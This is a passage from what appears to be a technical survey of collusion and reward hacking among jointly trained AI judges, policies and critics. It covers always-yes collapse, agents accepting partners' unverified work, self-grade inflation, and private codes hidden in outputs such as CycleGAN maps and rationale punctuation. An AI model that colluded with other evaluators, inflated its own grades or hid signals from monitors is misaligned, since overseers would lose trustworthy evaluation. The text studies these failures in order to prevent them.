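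A small judge may be unable to decode an elaborate signal, and a KL penalty keeps both models close to ordinary language, so there is good reason to doubt that weak models will invent complex codes. But these limits don't prevent the simplest pattern, approving everything, because it takes no skill.

The last premise is the most open to doubt, because two components may have to change together before either gains, but ordinary training changes each in the direction that benefits it given its partner's current behaviour. Economists have studied the same question in pricing software, where algorithms that never communicate can end up charging high prices.

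### How independent learners become coupled

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out one mechanism for collusion in a simple game. Two players each have two dollars and choose whether to invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If both invest, each ends with $2g$. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, the investor gets $g$ and the other ends with $2+g$. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

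Each player uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate of what each action is worth. A player usually takes the action with the higher estimate, occasionally picks at random, and updates only the estimate for the action it took. While both players invest, each occasionally tries keeping the money and earns more. One player switches, the other soon follows, and both earn only 2. Their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly, while their estimates for investing stay at the old high level because they rarely try it, so both go back to investing.

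Each error persists because the learner rarely tests it, and the errors coincide because each learner's payoff depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It happens without messages, memory of the other learner's moves or the threat of punishment.

For players who start with identical estimates, they derived the amount of random exploration that prevents it:

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

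Random choices on 18% of turns are enough when $g = 1.2$, but 67% are needed when $g = 1.8$. Below these thresholds, some starting estimates lead to lasting cooperation, in which the players invest at least half of the time. Another remedy, which needs less exploration, is to have learners update the estimates of all actions at the same speed, so that they do not become coupled.

The mechanism applies only partly to evaluators. GRPO compares several outputs sampled at the same time instead of storing an estimate for each action, so a judge's strict and lenient verdicts are tested against the same version of its partner. A pipeline that reuses old answers or stores value estimates is closer to the game. More generally, two learners can develop matching errors without communicating.

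*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that pricing algorithms collude only when someone sets their parameters jointly. It therefore treats such results as explicit collusion by the designers, whereas the common view is that they show tacit collusion, which arises without any explicit agreement. The argument is a reason to expect less collusion between competing firms, because rivals would have to coordinate on their software. It gives little reassurance about evaluators, because a single developer normally chooses the rewards, learning rates and starting weights of every component. That developer sets the parameters jointly from the start, even though nobody wants the components to collude.

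### Agreement without judgment

Two judges can agree perfectly without reading the answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and each judge is 80% accurate, with independent errors. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two judges that always say yes are only 50% accurate, but they agree 100% of the time. A reward based only on agreement therefore gives a higher score to the judges that ignore the answers than to the judges that evaluate them.

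Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for cases where nobody can check raters' work directly. Each rater's pay depends on other raters' reports. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed paying a rater 1 for agreeing with another rater on an item, minus the agreement expected by chance. The rule estimates chance agreement from how often each rater says yes on other items that the two do not share.

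| Pair of judges, half of the answers right | Agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both perfectly accurate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent, each 20% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both accept the longer half of the answers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

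(The closed formula in the paper omits a factor of two and would give 0.09 for the first row.) Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that rating carefully and truthfully is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher payoff.

The correction misses two failures, shown in the last two rows. Judges that reverse every verdict score as well as accurate ones, and judges that share an easily detected cue, here length, score as well as perfect judges even if the cue is unrelated to correctness. The proof excludes such cues by assuming that a rater who makes no effort can only guess. Dasgupta and Ghosh also assume that raters don't know who their co-raters are, whereas jointly trained judges may face the same partner at every step.

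Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that other rules have the same problem. If raters can see both an item's quality and an irrelevant cue, no rule based only on their reports, with no prior knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, can guarantee that honest rating earns the highest reward. It is impossible to tell from the reports alone which of the two the raters are using.

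A partial remedy is available, but only when the developer knows the cue. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that earlier work used conditional mutual information, which measures how much two reports reveal about each other once the cue is known. In the length example, a developer could score the judges separately on long and short answers. Both judges always say yes to long answers, so their agreement on those answers is exactly what chance would produce, and their score drops to 0.

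Trusted labels help more. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, careful rating becomes essentially the only equilibrium. This result again assumes that there is no low-effort cue. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using trusted reports. When no trusted report is available, the first pays raters by peer prediction and the second pays them a fixed amount. The second needs fewer trusted reports for a stronger guarantee, because a rater's pay does not depend on what other raters do.

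Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which people paid by peer prediction soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. People with no incentive to be truthful reported more truthfully. Participants were shown their potential earnings, which made coordination easier. Gao and colleagues list three other studies in which raters reported truthfully.

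Researchers now apply the same idea to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) rewards an answer for how much it helps another model predict a third party's answer:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

Here $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the answer to predict. An answer with no information about the others gets zero reward, as in the corrected score. The work uses this reward both to evaluate and to train models. In its theory, honest policies are a local optimum, so training that starts near an honest policy should stay near it. But other optima may exist, and a shared cue also helps one answer predict another.

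**When agreement starts to pay.** Plain agreement does not always lead to collapse immediately. With half of the answers right, a judge that switches to always saying yes agrees with a careful partner only 50% of the time, less than the 68% it had before. But the balance changes as the policy improves. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are right and $p$ the accuracy of both judges. Switching to "always yes" changes the rate of agreement by

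$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = (q-p)(2p-1)$$

For judges that do better than chance, this is positive once $q$ exceeds $p$. Two judges with 80% accuracy are therefore stable until the policy is right more than 80% of the time. After that, either judge gains by approving everything, even while its partner still judges carefully, and the partner then gains by doing the same, so they don't need to switch together.

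The corrected score removes this incentive, but it also rewards careful judging less as the policy improves. At $q = 0.9$, the careful pair scores about 0.065 instead of 0.18.

### Two ways a multi-agent system lost its standard

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained language models that take turns at three jobs. A solver writes a solution, an evaluator lists its faults, and a scorer reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The solver's reward rises with the score, and the evaluator's falls by the same amount. The scorer gets no reward for its verdict and loses a point only if its output has the wrong format. None of the rewards depends on checking the solution against a known correct answer.

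The researchers then removed one job at a time. Without the scorer, evaluators judged solutions directly. The solver's reward was the share of evaluators that supported its solution, and evaluators were rewarded for being consistent with one another. The average reward started near 0.8 and climbed towards 1.0 as the evaluators came to support every solution. This fits the definition of collusion, because the solver and evaluators all earned the maximum reward and verdicts that never vary have $H = 0$.

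Without the evaluator, the scorers judged solutions on their own. Average reward also started near 0.8 but then fell, because the scorers became steadily stricter. Since the reward went down, this is drift rather than collusion. The scorers' standard could shift because the training signal didn't reward any particular level of strictness.

| Version | Average over seven benchmarks, answering directly |
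|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.2 |
| Full system | 55.7 |
| Without the scorer | 54.1 |
| Without the evaluator | 53.4 |

The run with nearly perfect reward produced no improvement. It also did little damage, perhaps because identical rewards leave nothing to learn from.

In the full system the reward stayed near 0.5, and Xue and colleagues credit the opposed rewards with preventing both failures. But that steady average reveals little about how informative the scores were. They compared the rewards with known correct answers at intervals. Between steps 0 and 30, the share of all solutions that were correct rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. Among solutions the reward marked as correct, the share that were correct rose from 39.5% to 50.1%. The share of correct solutions that the reward marked as correct rose from 20.3% to 38.1% by step 10, then fell to 29.0% by step 30.

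If these figures describe the same solutions, about 24% of wrong solutions and 29% of right ones passed under the final scores, so $H$ is only 0.05. Opposed rewards prevented the two collapses, but the scores still predicted correctness poorly.

### When breaking the rule pays

An outside reward for correct verdicts does not rule out empty agreement either. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents work together over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task and then checks the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of its partner's work. But the log runs to thousands of characters, and the messages between the agents can carry only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject.

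Each verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the partner's work was correct. If the partner is right with probability $p$, accepting without the log earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more when $p > 0.5$. The agents were right about 87% of the time, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting, as the rule required, earned 1.3. With the untrained Qwen3.6-27B model, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes. Neither did so in the first episode, but they changed after repeated feedback that their rejections were wrong.

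This case shows why $H$ should measure how well verdicts separate faulty work from sound work, not how accurate they are. Switching from rejecting everything to accepting everything raises accuracy from 13% to 87%, but $H$ is 0 in both cases because neither verdict helps anyone find the 13% of work that is faulty.

A penalty for accepting faulty work helps only if it is large enough for the partner's accuracy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further $\lambda$. Accepting without evidence still pays unless

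$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to be about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$ and 196 at $p = 0.99$. A fixed penalty that is large enough now can therefore become too small as the models improve.

PROVE makes the training reward depend on evidence. An agent that accepts work without the complete log gets a reward of −1, and one that rejects it gets 0, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A separate reward for solving its own task keeps the agent from getting worse at it. After 192 training interactions, joint acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes on new task sequences, while success on the tasks themselves barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%.

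The result held when only one agent had the training. Paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. When messages were long enough to carry the log, acceptances without a complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts, although many of those that remained followed a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly different format. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, so it doesn't apply to judgments about the quality of an essay.

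The untrained agents learned to collude from the feedback in their memory, not through changes to their weights. The game therefore shows that the incentive is strong enough to change behaviour, but not how fast training would produce the same result. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a version of the game to test what sustains the collusion. After a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs of agents still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion completely.

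Replacing one agent with a fresh copy weakened the other agent's habit in two of the three models but did not end it. Without rewards, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, while the newcomer never did. Cahyono contrasts this with pricing algorithms, whose collusion is fitted to a particular rival and breaks down when a new one arrives. Under the third condition of the definition, the behavior that remains after the swap is a habit left over from collusion rather than collusion itself, since the agent gains nothing from its partner. If training had stored the same habit in the weights, clearing the memory would not remove it.

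### Private codes

Approving everything is easy to detect from the acceptance rate. A private code is harder to notice because the components' outputs look normal and vary from case to case, yet carry information that only the other component uses. Researchers found such private codes several times before anyone trained rubric generators.

In 2017 Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler examined CycleGAN, in which one network turns aerial photographs into street maps and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training penalised any difference between the original and recovered photographs, so that the map would match the scene. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet the recovered photographs had details that were not visible on the map, such as skylights on a roof, in the right place. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained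 pattern that people can barely see.

Mo Yu, Shiyu Chang and colleagues described a similar problem with text in 2019. A selector picks a few words from a review to explain the review's rating, and a predictor guesses the rating from those words alone. Both networks are rewarded when the guess is right. Because the selector reads the whole review, it can work out the rating and signal it with an arbitrary choice, such as a comma for bad reviews and a full stop for good ones. The predictor is then accurate even though the selected text explains nothing about the rating. Their remedy included a third network that tries to predict the rating from the words left over. The selector has to make this prediction difficult, so it can no longer leave out the informative words.

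A code like this can develop gradually. Suppose the selector chooses a comma with probability $0.5 + \delta$ for bad reviews and $0.5 - \delta$ for good ones, and the predictor guesses "bad" with probability $0.5 + \epsilon$ when it sees a comma and $0.5 - \epsilon$ when it does not. The guess is right with probability

$$0.5 + 2\delta\epsilon$$

If $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are both zero, neither network gains by changing alone. But gradient training moves $\delta$ in proportion to $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ in proportion to $\delta$, so a small accidental link grows exponentially. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the link by 1.02, and a link of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 230 steps. The code therefore doesn't have to arise in both networks at the same moment, which partly answers the doubt about whether optimisation reaches a collusive pattern.

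Natural language can change meaning in the same way. In 2019 Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, rewarding them only for the final German. The German improved while the English deteriorated, because the second model learned to translate whatever the first one produced. A penalty for unlikely English kept the sentences fluent, but they could still have the wrong meaning. The best results came from also requiring the English to match a picture of the scene. A KL penalty on a rubric generator may likewise keep the rubric readable without preserving the usual meaning of its words.

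Yuchen Lu, Soumye Singhal and colleagues tried a different remedy in 2020. They trained copies of the models on the task for a while, then trained the originals to imitate the copies' output, and repeated the cycle. They wanted the originals to learn what the copies had learned about the task without picking up all of the copies' peculiar use of language.

### Which designs leave a channel open

A rubric generator can pass the judge a verdict on a particular pair of answers only if it has information about those answers. In Xu and colleagues' system, the generator receives only the prompt, so if the answers are in random order, its rubric cannot reveal whether the first or the second is better. The generator can still push the judge towards a general preference, such as for longer answers. If the same prompts recur in training, it might also memorise what the preferred answers looked like,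 so the generator and judge should be tested together on new prompts.

EvoLM's generator also reads only the question, but its rubrics came to contain much of the answer. The share of criteria that state a specific expected value rose from 6.9% with the prompted model to 19.3%. In one mathematics example, a single criterion carried 80% of the weight and gave the correct maximum area as 144. Stating the value helps a small judge, which then only has to compare two numbers. It also means the generator decides which answer is correct, so if its number is wrong, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong and reward any answer that repeats the mistake.

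Some designs show the answers to the rubric writer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), for example, builds rubrics from candidate responses. It uses GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final outputs, to avoid disagreements between the two roles that could confuse the comparison. If a developer trained the two roles together in such a design, the rubric writer could pick the response it preferred and write whatever criterion made the judge choose it. The rubric would then no longer explain the verdicts, though they might still be accurate.

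Critiques almost always leave this channel open, because a critic has to read the answer it criticises. In CoMAS, the scorer reads the solution together with the evaluator's list of faults. In one published example, about the length of a copper wire, the solution used a radius ten times too large. The evaluator pointed this out, but also listed at least two faults that did not exist. The scorer correctly gave the lowest score, but blamed an incorrect value of π, which the evaluator had never mentioned. This shows that a critique can lead to the right verdict without the scorer using what it says, and the reward is then the same as for a careful reading. However, one example is not evidence of a code between the evaluator and the scorer.

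A developer can therefore close part of the channel by hiding the answers from the rubric generator, but can't hide them from a critic. Without the answers, though, the generator can only include the small details that separate strong answers if it predicts them from the prompt.

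## One model playing several evaluator roles

Using one network to both write and judge answers saves the developer the cost of running a second model, but training can then raise the score without improving the answers.

### Two ways to raise the same score

Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The average reward is then

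$$R = qs + (1-q)f$$

Better answers raise $q$, and the reward rises by $s - f$ for each unit of $q$. This difference is the measure $H$ from the definition of collusion. A more lenient judge raises $s$ and $f$ instead. If both rise by the same amount, the reward rises by that amount regardless of the quality of the answers.

With $q = 0.4$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, the reward is 0.50. Raising the share of right answers by ten percentage points would increase it to 0.55, while raising leniency by ten points would increase it to 0.60. As $s$ and $f$ both approach 1, $H$ falls to zero and better answers no longer increase the reward.

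A frozen judge leaves only the first route open. When the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the judge's score $R_\theta$ share the weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the average reward has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$$

The answer term, on the left, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The leniency term, on the right, makes the judge give higher scores to the answers the policy already writes.

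GRPO and similar methods normally treat the score as a fixed number, so they compute only the answer term. The judge may still become more lenient, but only as a side effect of sharing weights. If $g$ is the answer term, a step of size $\eta$ changes the judge's average score for the current answers by about $\eta\, g \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)]$. This change can be positive or negative, and the update does not bias it towards either.

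The leniency term becomes explicit when the optimiser also rewards the verdict. Suppose the model ends each answer with its own grade, and a pass earns 1. If it writes "pass" with probability $p$, the expected reward from the grade is $p$, so training pushes $p$ up however bad the answer is. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes that inflating the grade always beats an honest attempt in this arrangement. In its experiments, which covered three tasks and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the models inflated their grades only when their reward gave them an explicit incentive.

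### Always-yes collapse

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested self-judging on Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had already turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. Command R7B responded to the prompts and then checked its own answers against the checklists. The reward was 1 for passing every item, with partial credit for passing some.

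The researchers measured real progress with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. When they trained both roles on the model's own verdicts without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this failure always-yes collapse because the judge ends up approving almost every item.

They give two reasons for it. First, the judge starts with the same blind spots as the policy, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the policy most easily writes. Second, they argue that ordinary policy optimisation does not favour better answers over a more lenient judge. This is strictly true only if the update includes the leniency term. They describe the run as joint optimisation on the verifier's own reward but don't write out its update, so the leniency could have come from an explicit gradient or from the shared weights.

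Another of their runs helps separate the two reasons. They used the initial policy as a fixed verifier, which has the same blind spots but can't become more lenient. After 200 steps the IFEval score was 73.83%, almost exactly where it began. Shared blind spots may therefore explain why training didn't help, but the collapse probably required a judge that changed. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) also uses a frozen copy of the base policy as the judge in one of its baselines.

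Uniform approval alone also doesn't explain the 19-point fall in the score. A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from identical scores, and near-uniform approval did little damage in CoMAS. A fall that large suggests that the judge preferred worse answers before its verdicts became uniform, or that updates to the verdicts damaged the answers. The training also had no KL penalty to limit how far the model moved.

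### Gold examples, replayed examples and a penalty on yes-votes

Soft-SVeRL adds two terms to the policy's objective $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

The term $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ rewards the judge for matching labels on individual checklist items. Some items come from gold examples with known labels, which serve as the anchor. Others come from replays of the policy's own recent answers, and the model labels each of these by voting several times. An item is labeled yes if at least 75% of the votes are yes and no if at most 37.5% are. Training skips anything in between, so with eight votes it skips items with four or five yes-votes.

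The penalty $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is the rate of yes-votes on selected items from answers that failed the checklist. An item qualifies if at least one vote for it was yes. Dash and colleagues derive the penalty from the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\rho$, the same one as in the bilevel analyses of human feedback. To make that policy more likely to write answers known to be good, a judge with parameters $\phi$ should move in the direction

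$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla_\phi R_\phi(y)]\Big)$$

The evaluator should raise its scores for the good answers and lower them for the policy's current answers. The subtracted term is the leniency term with its sign reversed. Soft-SVeRL applies this subtraction only to failed answers, because applying it to all answers would also discourage yes-votes for good ones.

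This design has a weakness, because the judge's own votes decide which answers failed. If the judge approves everything, no answer fails, the penalty has nothing to act on, and every replayed example gets the label "yes". Only the gold examples can then correct the judge. The penalty can also discourage correct verdicts. If an answer meets two requirements out of three, it has failed, so the penalty also applies to the yes-votes for the two requirements it met. This may be why the smaller of the two penalty weights worked better:

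| Version, after 100 training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, 3 votes per item, $\lambda_p = 0.5$ | 74.77% |
| The same with $\lambda_p = 0.1$ | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added | 76.27% |
| 8 votes per item | 77.02% |

Each change to the method added less than one percentage point, or about four prompts out of 541, so it is uncertain how much any single change contributed. All four trained versions used gold examples, so the experiment doesn't show that replay and the penalty would work without outside labels. The runs were also only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed.

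The policy scored far higher with separate, larger verifiers. Using the same checklists, it reached 84.20% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.00% with a 120-billion-parameter judge, both after 500 steps. The extra training explains little of the difference, since these scores were already 82.41% and 84.00% at step 200. The policy reached 88.92% when a program checked the requirements exactly. Judge quality seems to matter more here than separate weights, because the frozen copy of the initial policy also had separate weights and produced no gain.

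The checklist made the smaller verifier much more discriminating. Judging one item at a time, it accepted 87% of the items the answer satisfied and 28% of those it did not, so $H$ was 0.59. When it judged whole answers at once, $H$ was only 0.14, and the trained policy scored 80.80%, compared with 84.20% with the checklist. With the larger verifier, judging whole answers worked slightly better than using the checklist, 85.58% to 85.00%.

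A stronger judge doesn't always make this much difference. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with itself as judge and compared the result with training under larger judges, including one with 30 billion parameters. Training with self-judging came close to training with the larger judges on all four benchmarks, which cover medical, scientific and research questions. The tasks and the reward calculation both differ from Soft-SVeRL's, so comparing the two papers doesn't show which difference made self-judging work better.

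### Collapse when tests reward both roles

A developer can remove the reward for leniency by basing both roles' rewards on facts the model can't change. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and compare them in pairs. A program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The judge gives each program in a pair a score, rescaled to $v$ between 0 and 1, and earns

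$$r = \tfrac12 \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2)\,(1 - |v_i - y_i|)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. A generous score can't raise the program's reward, so there is no gain from saying yes to everything. Singh and colleagues nevertheless identify two other ways for training to collapse.

The threshold of 0.2 in the formula prevents the "safe bet" collapse, in which the judge gives every program a score near 0.5. Without the threshold, a judge that gives a score of $v$ to a program that is correct with probability $p$ would earn an average of $pv + (1-p)(1-v)$. A score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5, while a firm verdict for the likelier outcome would earn an average of the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is never less than 0.5. But a judge that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones would lose nothing by scoring everything 0.5. With the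 threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a firm guess earns 0.5 on average even when $p = 0.5$. When the researchers omitted the threshold from a version that scored programs one at a time, the model's ability to write programs collapsed too.

The other collapse is a loop in which the policy writes empty or obviously wrong programs. The judge recognises them easily and earns almost full reward for scoring them near 0. The tests don't directly reward these programs, but if every program in a group fails, the policy's own reward produces no update. The judge's updates can still change the policy because the two share weights, and the joint objective rises when answers are easier to judge.

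V1 prevents the loop by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, so if every program fails, the judge gets no reward either. The rule depends on using tests to decide which programs are correct. If the model's own verdicts decided this, a pair of bad programs could satisfy the rule.

With these rules, sharing weights improved the programs. The share of problems solved on the first attempt was higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both methods generated eight outputs per problem in training, but V1 used four of its eight for judging. Training the judge on the model's current programs worked better than training it on programs the base model had written earlier.

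### Why self-improvement slows down

Even without a collapse, a model that learns from its own judgments may run out of things to learn. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modelled how this happens in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. In their method, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, scores them, and discards those that score below a threshold. It then trains on the remaining answer with the highest length-adjusted probability.

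Let $U_s$ be the average uncertainty of an ordinary answer, measured by its negative log-probability, and let $U_v$ be the same quantity for the selected answer. The first represents the solver and the second the verifier, with lower values taken to mean greater ability. Their gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, and the model assumes

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta \ge 0$$

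The solver improves faster than the verifier, so the gap narrows. Subtracting the equations and solving gives

$$G(t) = \frac{b}{k} + \delta e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_s(t) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\left(1 - e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}\right)$$

where $\delta = G(0) - b/k$. The formula for $U_v$ has $\beta$ in place of the $\alpha$ above the fraction line.

If the solver starts with an uncertainty of 100 and the verifier with 60, and $\alpha = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $b = 10$, the solver ends at 55 and the verifier at 45. Half of the change is complete after about 3.5 epochs (passes through the training data). Improvement stops when the gap between the two uncertainties reaches $b/k$, here 10, because choosing among the model's answers then adds too little to teach it more.

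A larger initial gap therefore allows more improvement, but its effect on the final result depends on where the gap comes from. The paper's main text gives the effect on the solver's final uncertainty as $-\beta/(\alpha-\beta)$ per unit of gap, which applies when the verifier is fixed and the solver starts out worse. Its proof gives $-\alpha/(\alpha-\beta)$, which applies when the solver's starting point is fixed and the verifier is better. In the example, each unit of improvement in the verifier lowers the solver's final uncertainty by 1.5, while each unit by which the solver starts out worse lowers it by 0.5. It seems unlikely in practice that a solver would end up better because it started out worse, and this seems a reason not to trust the equations far from the data they fit.

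Sun and colleagues assumed these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics, without deriving them from how networks learn. Exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties well over ten epochs, typically with $R^2$ above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). But a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth decline that levels off, so the good fit is only modest support for the mechanism. Accuracy improved in many runs. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, it rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on the training problems of the MATH dataset.

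The fit is to uncertainty, though, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, and after several epochs with one scoring method, both uncertainty and accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the model had trained on confident wrong answers. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B's selected answers became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight epochs, so the verifier had become worse than the solver, although the theory assumes the verifier is better.

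Correctness does not appear in the equations, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart. Any pair of uncertainties with a gap of $b/k$ is a fixed point, just as any shared error was a fixed point for the two judges without an anchor. Outside data can reopen the gap, but only if it is better than what the model would have chosen. When Sun and colleagues replaced some selected answers with ones from the larger DeepSeek-V3, average accuracy on MATH rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On easier school problems, it rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B.

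### What the guarantees for self-rewarding training assume

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic theoretical case in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where they prove that repeated self-rewarding can make a model stable even if it starts out unsure of its answers. In round $t$, the reward for an answer is the current model's own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y)$. This reward stays fixed during the round, so there is no leniency term within it, and a KL penalty keeps the next model close to the current one.

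Let $y^*$ be the answer the model considers most likely. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the probability that the model gives $y^*$ no more than $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right]$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*)$ over prompts, so it is large when the starting model assigns low probability to $y^*$. Its contribution shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues use this to explain why self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

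The theorem rules out one kind of collapse by assuming that the constants $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout training. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its most likely and second most likely answers. If the model loses confidence in its answers, $c$ falls towards zero and the bound no longer guarantees anything. The theorem doesn't prove that $c$ stays high enough for the bound to be useful.

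The definition of $c$ also weakens the claim about poor starting models. Because $c$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays. More rounds can therefore reduce the bracket by at most half. For long answers, $c$ may be tiny. If a model gives each word of its favourite 100-word answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003.

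The choice of reward separately rules out always-yes collapse, because probabilities add up to 1 and the model can't raise its score for every answer at once. A judge that writes "yes" or "no" about each answer can say "yes" to all of them, so the theorem does not cover the kind of training that failed in Soft-SVeRL.

No assumption requires the favourite answer to be right. With a KL penalty of weight $\rho$, the ideal update is

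$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\rho}$$

If two possible answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and $\rho = 1$, the probability of the more likely answer rises to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96 over three rounds, whether or not that answer is right.

Self-rewarding can still be useful when the answer the model gives most often is usually right. Suppose that answer is right on 70% of such questions, and the model initially gives it with probability 0.6. The model's accuracy is then 54% at first and about 68% after three rounds. Further rounds bring accuracy closer to 70% but never above it, while the model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer on the other 30% of questions.

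## Why agreement among judges is weak evidence of correctness

A second learner can correct some of the mistakes that self-rewarding entrenches, provided it doesn't make them too.

### When two learners can teach each other

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, trained two classifiers to recognise the home pages of university courses. One used the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier labelled the four unlabelled pages it was most confident about, and both then trained on the enlarged set. Over five trials, their combined error rate averaged 5.0%, compared with 11.1% after training on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page classifier's error rate halved, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

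Their theorem explains how a poor classifier can train a good one. It assumes that each source of information is enough to classify a page by itself, and that the two sources are independent given the right label. This means that among course pages, the words on a page don't help predict the words in its links, and the same is true among other pages.

Suppose half of all pages are course pages. The page classifier flags 20% of pages, and 70% of the flagged pages are course pages, so it flags 28% of course pages and 12% of the others. Because its mistakes are unrelated to the link words, these two rates hold whatever the links contain. Given enough pages, the link classifier can learn which link words go with each rate, and so recognise course pages without further labels.

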